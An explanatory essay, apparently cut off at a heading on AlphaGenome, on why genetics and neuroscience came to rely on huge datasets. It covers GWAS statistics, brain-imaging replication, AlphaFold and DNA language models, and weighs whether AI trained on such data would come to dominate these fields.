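# Large datasets in genetics and neuroscience, and whether AI built to read them would dominate these fields

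## Why did genetics and neuroscience come to depend on large datasets?

Genetics is the study of inheritance, particularly how differences in DNA contribute to differences in height, disease or behaviour. Neuroscience is the study of the nervous system. Both fields now depend on datasets too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. One British project has sequenced the full DNA of 490,640 people and collected more than a billion images from body and brain scans. Some forecasters infer that AI systems trained directly on such measurements will become far better than human scientists in these fields. To judge that inference, it helps to know that researchers wanted so much data mostly because small studies had misled them.

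### DNA, genes and neurons

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. A human genome, the full set of DNA in a cell, is about three billion letters long, and each person carries two copies, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell can copy into a related molecule, RNA, usually to make a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and the parts that end up in the RNA make up only 2–3% of the genome. Some of the remaining DNA controls when and where genes are active.

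Almost every cell in a body holds the same DNA. A liver cell differs from a brain cell because it uses different genes. Gene expression is the degree to which a cell uses a gene, and biologists usually measure it by counting the gene's RNA copies.

A variant is a place where one genome differs from another, often by a single letter. Most variants have little or no effect on health, but a few disable a gene and cause disease on their own. Height, depression and most other traits that interest doctors and psychologists depend on thousands of variants, each with a very small effect.

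A human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses. One neuron passes signals to another at a synapse, a tiny junction where a pulse in the first cell makes a pulse in the second more or less likely. A single neuron can have thousands of synapses.

### The candidate-gene era

Until the mid-2000s, reading variants across every participant's whole genome cost too much. Geneticists therefore picked one "candidate gene" on biological grounds and checked whether people with one version of it had a disease more often than people with another.

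Much of this work was on depression. Twin studies put its heritability, the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences, at about 37%, so researchers had reason to look for the genes involved. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical that carries signals across synapses, and the gene SLC6A4 encodes the protein that clears serotonin away. A repetitive stretch of DNA called 5-HTTLPR lies next to the working part of that gene. It comes in a short and a long form, and laboratories could measure it cheaply. Early reports linked it to depression, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In the early 2000s Caspi and colleagues proposed that stressful events did more harm to people who carried the short form, which would explain the inconsistency. By 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. A 2014 review, *The Genetics of Major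 Depression*, counted over 1,500 search hits for genetic association studies of the disorder and almost 200 genes under test, with few research groups in agreement.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, identified 18 genes that researchers had studied in connection with depression at least ten times between 1991 and 2016. Following a preregistered analysis plan, they looked for the effects of those genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They used eight measures of depression, tested for interactions with childhood abuse, adult trauma and poverty, and set a lenient threshold for statistical significance. Of the 16 variants that earlier studies had favoured, only one met the threshold, on one measure, and its effect was so small that a reliable test of it would need over 100,000 people. No interaction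 met the threshold. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

Defenders of candidate genes replied that very large studies measure depression crudely, often by questionnaire. Border and colleagues ran simulations and found that even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been decided by coin toss, a sample like theirs would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for a typical small study to detect. Their measurements were also good enough to show real influences, since people who reported childhood trauma had about 1.66 times the odds of depression.

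Evidence has since strengthened for one of the 18 genes, DRD2, which encodes a dopamine receptor. It had already shown a signal in one of the two main datasets of 2019. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations*, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium's depression working group (2025) compared 688,808 people who had depression with 4.36 million who did not, and DRD2 had the strongest association of 18,737 genes. So at least one biological hunch was reasonable, but the small studies had no way to tell DRD2 apart from the other 17 genes.

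Small samples and selective publication explain why so many of these studies had reported success. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of gene–environment interactions from 2000 to 2009, in which the median sample was 345 people. With so few participants, chance alone produces sizeable differences between groups, and a tiny true effect reaches statistical significance only if chance inflates it. Because journals prefer significant results, the literature fills up with inflated or nonexistent effects. Consistent with this, the same review found that 96% of first reports were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

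Candidate-gene studies have not disappeared. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent systematic review, assessed a body of them and concluded that any single common variant was statistically unlikely to reliably produce a large interaction.

### How a genome-wide association study works

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) replaced candidate-gene studies, in which researchers chose which genes to test. In a GWAS, researchers test hundreds of thousands or millions of variants for association with a trait, whether or not anyone has a theory about them.

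They begin by collecting DNA and a measurement of the trait from many people. A chip then reads each person's letters at several hundred thousand positions. Neighbouring variants tend to pass from parent to child together, so a computer can compare each person's pattern with a reference set of fully sequenced genomes and fill in millions of positions that the chip skipped. Geneticists call this step imputation. After discarding unreliable readings, they take one variant at a time and fit a simple equation:

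trait = β × (number of copies of the variant: 0, 1 or 2) + adjustments + unexplained remainder

The number β is the estimated effect of one extra copy. For a disease, which a person either has or lacks, the equation predicts the odds instead. The adjustments cover age, sex and ancestry, and ancestry matters a good deal. Researchers who ran a GWAS of chopstick use without adjusting for ancestry would find associations all over the genome, simply because people who use chopsticks daily more often have East Asian ancestors.

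The result is a list of a million or more effects, each with a p-value, which is the probability of an association at least that strong if the variant had no connection with the trait. Scientists in many fields accept a p-value below 0.05, but across a million unconnected variants that rule would yield about 50,000 false positives. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which for one million tests gives 5 × 10⁻⁸. One million is roughly the number of independent common variants in the human genome, after accounting for the tendency of neighbouring variants to be inherited together. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, reached a similar threshold of about 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They repeatedly shuffled real British data so that any association could only be due to chance, recorded the smallest p-value each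 time, and extrapolated to complete coverage of the genome.

The samples are enormous mostly because the effects are small, and only partly because of this threshold. Let v be the share of the variation in a trait that one variant explains, and N the number of people in the study. The expected strength of the signal, in units of its own random error, is roughly √(N × v). A signal must exceed 1.96 to pass the 0.05 threshold and 5.45 to pass 5 × 10⁻⁸, and for an 80% chance of passing, the expected signal must be 0.84 above the cutoff. Adding 0.84 to each cutoff and squaring the result shows that N must be about 8/v at the ordinary threshold and about 40/v at the genome-wide one. The stricter threshold therefore makes the required sample five times larger. By comparison, reducing v from 1% to 0.01% makes it 100 times larger, which at the genome-wide threshold means about 400,000 people instead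 of 4,000.

By the same rule, a study of 345 people could reliably detect only variants that account for over 2% of the variation, even at the lenient threshold. Detecting the strongest single signal in a large depression GWAS of 2018 would take about 34,100 people at that threshold, a hundred times as many.

Once samples were large enough, researchers began to find many associations. *Mental Health as a Mediator of the Association Between Educational Inequality* reports that the 2018 depression study by Wray and colleagues had 135,458 cases and found 44 associated regions of the genome. A later analysis with some 371,000 cases found 243. The consortium's 2025 study found 697 separate associations in 635 regions, about fourteen times as many regions as in 2018, with five times as many cases. *15 years of GWAS discovery* (Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of height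 in more than five million people that found about 12,000 associated variants, nearly exhausting what can be learned from common variants in people of European ancestry. Researchers can add such effects up into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from the genome. They cannot read causes straight off the list, however, because a harmless variant will show an association if it is usually inherited with a harmful one.

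### Brain scans and behaviour

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem some years later. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the structure of a living brain, and functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Many researchers have used both to look for brain features associated with intelligence, personality or mental illness. Scanner time costs around $1,000 an hour, and the median imaging study has about 25 participants.

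Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured how strong such associations are. They used three of the largest collections of scans, covering about 50,000 people in total: a study of American children aged 9 and 10, a smaller one of adults aged 22 to 35, and UK Biobank, the British project mentioned at the start, whose participants in this analysis were 40 to 69. In the 3,928 children with the cleanest scans, they correlated 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background with the thickness of the brain's outer layer and with how closely activity in pairs of regions rises and falls together. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. Ignoring the sign, the median of some 11 million correlations was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that held up in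 a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

With 25 participants, chance can easily move a measured correlation by 0.5 in either direction, so two laboratories can reach opposite conclusions. Marek and colleagues found that when a study had fewer than 500 people, a significant result reappeared in a second sample of equal size about 5% of the time. With nearly 2,000 people, it reappeared 25% of the time. The rule of thumb from genetics, which divides 8 by the share of variation explained to estimate the sample needed, also applies here. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for 0.36% of the variation, and 8 divided by 0.0036 is about 2,200, the sample size Marek and colleagues give for detecting such a correlation at the ordinary significance threshold. With a correction for the number of tests, they put it at 9,500.

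Marek and colleagues stress that small samples work well for other kinds of brain imaging, such as mapping the average layout of the brain, studying the effects of an injury, or scanning the same person many times before and after a treatment. Effects in these studies are larger, and each person can serve as their own comparison. Researchers need thousands of participants to study how ordinary differences between brains relate to ordinary differences between people. Replication failures continue in this kind of research. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* describes one, but does not conclude that no link exists.

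### Training a model and testing it

Single features of the brain reveal so little that a natural response is to combine thousands of them using machine learning. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a handful to many billions. To train one, researchers repeatedly run examples through it, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error.

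A model with enough adjustable numbers can match its training examples perfectly but predict poorly on new ones, because it has fitted the noise in those examples as well as the real patterns. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and test the model on them. Marek and colleagues trained models to relate whole patterns of brain structure or activity to cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. The average correlation between the brain measures and the psychological ones was 0.46 in the people used for training, but only 0.17 in held-out people.

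A score on held-out data should also be compared with a baseline, a simple method that a new model must outperform before it can be said to have learned something useful. For a test of accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary, the best of these models reached a correlation of 0.39 in held-out children, compared with 0.16 for the strongest single brain connection, so combining features clearly improved on that baseline.

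Researchers disagree about how many people such models require. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied to Marek and colleagues that models which pool signals across the brain avoid many of the weaknesses of tests that examine one feature at a time, and can replicate without thousands of participants. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, add that replicability depends on study design as well as sample size. Both points seem fair, but neither justifies using 25 people to search for the brain region behind a personality trait.

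### What the datasets hold now

Several kinds of collection grew out of this experience. Biobanks store biological samples and health information from large numbers of volunteers. UK Biobank has done the most for genetics. Others include FinnGen in Finland, Biobank Japan, and the Million Veteran Program and All of Us in the United States. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* (Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2025) identified about 1.5 billion variants, nearly 19 times as many as the older combination of chips and imputation had captured. Beyond a certain number of participants, additional genomes revealed no new common variants, but the count of the rarest variants was still rising steeply when the last participant was added.

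Half a million people is still too few for some purposes. A disease that affects 1% of people over a lifetime will supply only about 5,000 cases, as Abdellaoui and colleagues point out, so psychiatric geneticists still have to pool many specialised studies. The volunteers are also a narrow group. In the sequencing project, 93.5% had non-Finnish European ancestry.

The same volunteers provided the largest collection of human scans. UK Biobank scanned its 100,000th participant in July 2025, by which time it had over a billion images of brains, bodies and bones. According to its website, the project is more than three times the size of any comparable one.

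Single-cell atlases record gene expression in individual cells instead of averaging it across a tissue sample. Each atlas is a table of counts, with a row for every cell and a column for each of some 20,000 genes. The largest public collections have on the order of a hundred million rows.

Biologists also want large datasets because some questions have far too many possible answers to test one by one, as the biologist Jacob Kimmel (2026) points out in *The new era of predictive biology*. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible DNA sequences of 100 letters, any of which might be the best switch for turning up a given gene. Altering every pair of genes in one simple type of cell would take about 10⁸ experiments. Kimmel proposes testing a broad sample of the possibilities, training a model on the results, and using the model to search the rest. This is a reason to gather data even when each effect is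 large enough to stand out from statistical noise.

Connectomes are maps of neurons and the synapses between them. Researchers make them by tracing neurons through stacks of electron-microscope images. The map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain contains about 140,000 neurons and tens of millions of synapses. For mammals, the large published maps each cover about a cubic millimetre of tissue.

Recordings of neural activity have grown too. A thin probe covered in electrodes can pick up the pulses of several hundred neurons in a living animal at once. Microscopes can follow tens of thousands of neurons that glow when active. The largest experiments have followed about a million, but at that scale the images come too slowly to separate one pulse from the next.

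### One format and many

The two fields produce very different data for training a model. DNA sequences use the same four letters in every laboratory and species, so a new genome can be added to the old ones with little conversion. Position 1,000,000 on a given human chromosome also means much the same thing in every person. Traits are harder to standardize. The depression consortium had to merge diagnoses from clinical interviews, health records, questionnaires and people's own reports. Even so, the genetic influences on these versions of depression overlapped heavily, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.88.

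Brain data vary between projects even before researchers relate them to a trait. Marek and colleagues used three collections of MRI scans, but one project scanned each person's resting brain activity for 60 minutes, another for 20 and the third for 6. When the same person's brain connections were measured twice, the two measurements correlated at 0.79 in the project with the longest scans and at 0.39 in the one with the shortest. Careful processing can compensate for such differences, since in samples of equal size all three collections gave similar ranges of correlation with cognitive ability.

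No comparable processing exists to reconcile data from different instruments. A functional scan gives one reading of blood oxygen for a cube of tissue a few millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. An electrode records the pulses of single neurons, more often in a mouse than in a person, and the pulses change depending on whether the animal is running, sleeping or choosing between two levers. A connectome shows the wiring between neurons but not their activity. A neuron in one mouse's cortex also has no exact counterpart in the next mouse, whereas a given position in one human genome has a matching position in every other.

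## What is the argument that AI built for such data would dominate?

The argument for dominance is that AI trained on genetic and neuroscience data would notice what scientists miss and outperform them. Human senses evolved for faces, voices and moving objects, so a person can recognize a friend's face in a fraction of a second but cannot tell, by looking at a stretch of DNA, whether it turns a gene on. A computer program can learn from DNA letters or electrode readings in much the same way as it learns from photographs.

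"Data-native AI" here means an AI system trained directly on a field's measurements, such as DNA sequences, gene expression or neural recordings, rather than mainly on text about them. It is not an established term. A general-purpose model is a large language model trained mostly on text and code, though it may call specialized tools.

### The four premises

1. Progress in genetics and neuroscience depends on finding patterns in data that people cannot perceive.
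2. AI systems can learn those patterns directly from the data.
3. Finding the patterns produces discoveries.
4. Nothing else limits progress nearly as much.

If all four steps hold, a good enough AI system built to read these large datasets should come to dominate both fields. This four-step version is a reconstruction that combines parts of the argument made by different writers from 2002 onwards.

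History gives only mixed support to the claim that these fields are held back by patterns people can't perceive. Genetics recovered from the candidate-gene era through larger samples and an equation simple enough for an undergraduate statistics course. In neuroscience, the correlations between brain scans and behaviour are weak, and a more perceptive observer can't make them strong. The claim would have better support if a model found something new in data that competent statisticians had already searched thoroughly, and the finding held up when others checked it.

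It is easier to test whether AI can learn the patterns than whether those patterns lead to discoveries. Researchers have run the first kind of test many times on models of DNA, cells and brains, comparing them with baselines on held-out data. A good score does not show that the patterns lead to discoveries, because a model can predict who will develop a disease without revealing what would prevent it. Showing that requires cases in which a model's output led to a mechanism or a treatment that experiments then confirmed.

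The claim that nothing else limits progress nearly as much carries more weight than it seems to. Suppose that analysing data takes up a share p of the time needed for a discovery, and that AI makes the analysis s times faster. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If analysis takes up half the time, then even instantaneous analysis only doubles the pace. A tenfold gain requires analysis to take up at least 90% of the time. The formula assumes that AI doesn't reduce the remaining work, but it might, because a reliable enough prediction can replace an experiment. The relevant evidence is therefore how much of their time scientists spend on analysis and how often a prediction lets a laboratory skip a step.

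### Three meanings of "dominate"

The weakest form of dominance is predictive dominance, in which an AI system makes better predictions than any human method on the questions a field's researchers care about. This need not put any scientists out of work. Computer models forecast next week's weather far better than a meteorologist looking at the sky, and weather services still employ meteorologists.

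A stronger claim, which can be called discovery dominance, is that AI systems would make most new discoveries. This is harder to measure because credit is hard to assign. If a biologist poses a question, a model ranks 20,000 genes and a laboratory tests the top ten, all three contribute to the result. One workable test is whether people with the older tools would have made the same discovery at about the same time.

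The strongest claim is replacement, meaning that the field would no longer need human scientists at all.

These claims require different support. Predictive dominance requires only that AI can learn the patterns, and learn them better than rival methods do. Discovery dominance requires all four premises. Replacement requires more, because a system working without human researchers would also have to choose worthwhile questions, get experiments done and recognize when a result was too good to be true. A record score on a prediction task is therefore weak evidence for replacement, although enthusiasts sometimes treat it as a first step.

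### Senses that humans lack

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) discusses the idea of giving a machine a new sense. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organization concerned with machines at or above human intelligence. He used "sensory modality" to mean both a sense organ, such as the eye, and the brain's processing of its input. In human vision, early layers of processing pick out simple features such as contrasts between light and dark, and later layers combine these into shapes and objects. He noted that in monkeys and other nonhuman primates, about half of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is used only to process vision.

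Programmers have no comparable machinery for reading the low-level instructions that a computer executes, so they must reason through them slowly and explicitly. Yudkowsky suggested that a machine with a "codic cortex", his name for a sense for code, might outperform human programmers even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive.

A white shirt looks white at noon and at sunset, although the light reaching the eye is quite different, because the visual system corrects for the illumination. Yudkowsky wrote that a sense for code should likewise recognize two programs as the same procedure when they do the same job in different ways, such as two programs that generate the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) but are written in different styles. The genetic equivalent would be to recognize that two stretches of DNA with few letters in common turn on the same gene in the same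 kind of cell.

The analogy suits genetics better than neuroscience. Yudkowsky proposed starting an AI in a small virtual world and giving it accurate information about that world's basic elements. The AI would then not have to reconstruct its surroundings from indirect signals, a task that accounts for most of the complexity of natural senses. DNA sequencing comes fairly close to this, since the letters in the file match those in the cell, apart from some errors. Functional MRI is far from it, because a model trained on scans has to infer the activity of neurons from blood oxygen.

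Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who led an open-source project called OpenCog. In the interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), he described the internet as an environment of satellite readings, webcams and billions of documents. He questioned whether an AI modelled on human thinking would suit a world so different from the one humans perceive, but he did not predict that an AI with a different design would dominate.

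In the second part of Dambrot's interview, Goertzel said he was already working with Genescient, a drug company, to analyse genetic data using machine learning. He hoped to add OpenCog's probabilistic reasoning and concept learning so that the system would also think about what it had found. Evidently he did not expect pattern-finding alone to be enough.

In neuroscience, Goertzel also expected people to move from tracing neurons through three-dimensional images to correcting software's mistakes, and eventually to become unnecessary for this task. At the time, people were better than software at tracing, and a project at Johns Hopkins University planned to recruit volunteers online to do it. Much of what he predicted has happened. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes a 2024 collaboration between Harvard and Google that used AI to reconstruct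 a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. The images contained over 150 million synapses and took up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Goertzel's forecast covered only tracing, however, which is one step in studying a brain.

### Patterns without theories

A second argument holds that scientists' theories are themselves an obstacle. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made this case in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that, given enough data, correlation is sufficient, and researchers can let algorithms find patterns without first proposing a hypothesis. One of his examples was the biologist Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of previously unknown species without knowing what most of them looked like or how they lived. Anderson was writing about statistics and computing power, and did not predict that machines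 would replace scientists.

Genome-wide association studies, which were multiplying as he wrote, partly support his argument, since they succeeded where guesses about particular genes had failed. But they still rely on theory. Researchers have to know that ancestry can produce misleading associations, and more data would only make an uncorrected error look more certain.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), drew a related lesson from the history of AI in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while, but then search (trying out many possibilities) and learning, general methods that improved with more computing power, overtook those programs. The lesson was bitter because the researchers' hard-won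 expertise had turned out to be a distraction.

*AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* (Albergotti, 2026) applies this to the life sciences. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, wrote the column in July 2026 after several days of meetings with biotechnology leaders in Boston. He reports that drugs found by brute-force analysis of huge datasets are about to reach the market, and he expects future discoveries to come from large-scale pattern recognition, without anything like a human understanding of the biology. Of the writers discussed so far, he comes closest to claiming that finding patterns produces discoveries. However, the column is an opinion piece that names none of the drugs and does not compare their success rate with that of drugs found in other ways.

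Applying Sutton's argument to biology also overlooks a difference in cost. A Go program can play millions of games against itself overnight and learn from each result. A new measurement of a cell or a brain requires chemicals, animals or volunteers, and it doesn't become cheap just because computing does. Albergotti seems well aware of this, since his forecast relies on robots that handle mice and laboratories that run around the clock. Even in this enthusiastic version of the argument, experiments are a bottleneck that someone must widen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only pattern-finding matters much.

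There is still a reason to expect general learning methods to work on living things. In a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests that most natural things, including the behaviour of a cell, have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time. If he is right, biological data are far from random and contain structure for a learning algorithm to find, though how much data it would need is a separate question.

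### What AI researchers expected in the early 2010s

Between 2011 and 2013, the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed a list of questions to experts, including AI researchers. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the interviews. Kruel asked whether AI would ever "overwhelmingly outperform humans at typical academic research", as it might soon do in trivia contests. IBM's Watson had recently beaten two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

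Three of the answers appear in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona was the most favourable to the argument. He had learned from sixty years of AI that specialization is easy and generality is hard, so a narrow area of science might be easier for a machine than the common sense a household robot needs. He thought it very likely that machines would do much of the creative work in some areas. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, did not expect machines to gain an overwhelming lead over people in all activities, because the two differ in hardware, experience and motivation, but his answer leaves open such a lead in a few.

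J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist, gave the strongest reply. He wrote that much of research consists of experiments and data gathering, which are "mostly resource-limited rather than smarts-limited", so greater intelligence would not relieve the bottleneck. Goertzel and Richard Loosemore also discussed the slowness of experiments as a possible objection to very rapid AI progress. None of the three singled out genetics or neuroscience. Cohen was optimistic because a scientific field can be narrow, and he did not mention data that humans cannot perceive.

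### AlphaFold

People who argue that AI built to read large datasets would dominate genetics and neuroscience had few results in biology to cite before 2020. Since then, they have been able to point to AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Their order follows from the gene's DNA and is easy to read. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does, for example whether it can digest sugar or bind to a virus. Each chain could fold in an enormous number of ways. Finding the real shape of one protein in a laboratory can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for fifty years.

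The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, was one of two institutions in place long before DeepMind entered the field. It is a public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they have worked out, as lists of atoms and their coordinates. Journals came to require a deposit before they would publish a structure. By 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures that could be used for training. If the average structure had cost $100,000, replacing them all would cost $17 billion.

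The other institution was a contest. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) have collected the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined, or are about to determine, but have not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory results. No one can fit a model to the answers, because the answers are not public. The main score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of an atom. The score is the average of the four percentages:

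GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

The first AlphaFold won in 2018, but its median score on the hardest class of proteins was a little under 60, and Kohli concedes that it was not accurate enough to be scientifically useful. The team, led by John Jumper, then redesigned the system. AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences, which shows which positions change together across species. These positions are probably close together in space, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often does harm unless the other changes to match. A neural network repeatedly revises its estimates of how each pair of amino acids is related, and a second network converts these into atomic coordinates. The system then feeds its result back in to refine it, and also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction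 is.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest proteins. CASP's organizers informally considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the backbone's position, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Kohli puts the number of users at over three million. Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins.

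In this case, one program's predictions dominated those of every rival on an important problem, under strict conditions. The result also answers Hall's objection in one instance, because many biologists can now look up a predicted structure instead of spending years determining it. But the program is nowhere near replacing laboratory work. Laboratory structures remain the standard that predictions have to meet, and Kohli's list of open questions includes how proteins change shape and what they do.

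AlphaFold is also an imperfect example of the bitter lesson. Its learning method was broadly general, but experts chose its inputs, and its design drew on decades of knowledge about protein geometry and evolution. DeepMind worked closely with structural biologists.

### How far genetics and neuroscience share its advantages

Kohli attributes AlphaFold's success to three things: a vast number of possible structures to search, a clear and measurable goal, and plentiful training data. CASP added an easy and trustworthy way to score predictions. Some of this was a matter of choice, since DeepMind selects problems using a framework of four conditions, according to the newsletter Decoding Bio. AlphaFold therefore shows what AI can do with a problem that experts picked as suitable, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do with the problems they passed over.

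A given protein usually folds into much the same shape every time, so there is a right answer to aim for. Some questions in genetics also have one. For example, a laboratory can measure how much a one-letter change alters the activity of a particular gene in a particular type of cell, and a model can try to predict the number. Which variants cause depression is a much less definite question, because studies define depression in different ways. Questions in neuroscience vary in the same way. How strongly a neuron will respond to a picture is a well-defined quantity, but there is no agreed form for an answer to how a brain stores a memory, so a computer could not mark one.

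Genetics has better data for AI than neuroscience does. DNA sequences share one format and contain the evolutionary record that AlphaFold used, in which natural selection has acted on countless mutations and removed many of the harmful ones. Brain activity leaves no such record, so a model of the brain has only the mismatched recordings that laboratories have made.

Scoring predictions takes little effort in either field when they can be checked against measurements that were already made and held back. The claims that matter most to patients take far more work to test. To find out whether a predicted drug target is real, or whether stimulating some part of the brain relieves depression, researchers need experiments and then clinical trials, which can take years for a single prediction. CASP could score predictions for dozens of proteins in one season because laboratories had already done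 the slow work of determining their structures.

Questions about what a DNA sequence does inside a cell are therefore the most similar to protein folding. Questions about whole people, and most questions about brains, are less similar.

### The comparison with people who use tools

The argument begins with its most persuasive claim, that a machine able to perceive these data will win because humans cannot perceive them. But radio astronomy has done well even though humans cannot perceive radio waves, because astronomers built receivers that turn the waves into images. Geneticists likewise have software that condenses half a million genomes into a chart with a few hundred peaks, and neuroscientists have programs that pick out the signals of individual neurons from noisy electrode recordings. Since no scientist in these fields relies on unaided senses, AI should be compared with a team of scientists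 using the best available statistics and software. AlphaFold met that standard at CASP, where its rivals were specialists running the best programs they had.

Better perception also cannot remove the noise in a sample, which limits an AI system as much as a person. Suppose a variant's effect is so weak that a genome-wide search needs about 400,000 people to detect it. If an AI system used other evidence to pick out that variant in advance, researchers could test it alone at the ordinary significance threshold, but they would still need about 80,000 people to confirm the association. This fivefold reduction in sample size is valuable, but it is the most that knowing exactly where to look could achieve in this kind of study.

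AI has more to offer where the usual tools are too simple. A polygenic score, for example, only adds up the effects of single variants. A neural network could learn that a variant matters only in one type of cell, or only alongside certain neighbouring DNA letters, without anyone having proposed the idea. It could also combine several kinds of data, such as DNA from hundreds of species and measurements of gene activity, to supply information that the sample of patients lacks. If data-native systems do far outperform scientists using ordinary statistics, it will most likely be for these reasons.

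Scientists can adopt those systems too. Once a biologist can run AlphaFold on a laptop, AlphaFold's abilities count on the human side of the comparison. Kohli writes that AI can go beyond human abilities in learning from genetic data, which is close to the argument's premise, but he calls present systems a tool in the hands of scientists. Ross King, who has spent decades building robots that plan and run their own experiments, takes a similar view in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*. He says AI is superhuman at some parts of science, such as reading every paper, but is not yet better than humans on its own. He adds that a human with AI is better than a human alone.

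King's ranking does not compare a human working with AI against AI alone, and discovery dominance and replacement both depend on that comparison. The result can change over time. In chess, a person working with a program could beat a program playing alone for some years after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. A chess match between the two sides can be finished in an afternoon, but in biology both sides would have to start with the same data and budget, and a laboratory would have to test whatever each proposed.

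## How well do models trained on DNA predict the effects of mutations?

Predicting what a change in DNA does inside a cell is the problem in genetics that most resembles protein folding, so AI trained directly on biological data ought to do well at it. Such predictions are needed because there are far too many possible changes for laboratories to test. Each of the genome's three billion letters could change into any of three others, which makes about nine billion possible single-letter variants.

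A variant can do harm in several ways. A missense variant swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. Other variants disrupt splicing, in which the cell cuts sections out of a gene's RNA copy and joins up the rest. A variant can also change a gene's expression, or how much the cell uses it, for example by damaging a site where a protein attaches to the DNA and switches the gene on. Missense variants are the easiest to interpret because biologists have known since the 1960s which DNA letters specify which amino acids. They have no equivalent code for the DNA that controls splicing and expression.

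### Two ways to learn from DNA

Researchers train a supervised model to read the letters in a stretch of DNA and predict laboratory measurements, such as the amount of RNA that a liver cell makes from each part of that stretch. To score a variant, they run the model once with the original letter and once with the new one, then compare the two predictions.

A DNA language model needs no laboratory measurements beyond the sequences themselves. Its training task is to predict letters, either the next one in a sequence or some that researchers have hidden, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict words. Once trained, it can assign a probability to any sequence, and the score of a variant is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

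score = log P(altered sequence) − log P(reference sequence)

Suppose the reference sequence is ACGT and a variant changes the G to an A. The probabilities here are invented. The model gives the first A a probability of 0.3 and the C after it 0.4. For the third letter, it gives G 0.6 and A 0.05. The final T has a probability of 0.5 after ACG and 0.2 after ACA. Multiplying these gives 0.036 for the reference sequence and 0.0012 for the altered one, which is 30 times less probable. The score is the natural logarithm of 0.0012/0.036, about −3.4. Part of the drop comes from the T, which is unchanged but less probable after ACA.

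The score can help identify harmful mutations because natural selection has left few of them in the genomes used for training, so the model will give them low probabilities. The score should be less informative about variants that cause disease only in old age, since these barely affect how many children a person has. It also doesn't show what goes wrong or in which tissue. A supervised model can predict both, but a predicted change in some measurement may be harmless.

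### AlphaGenome

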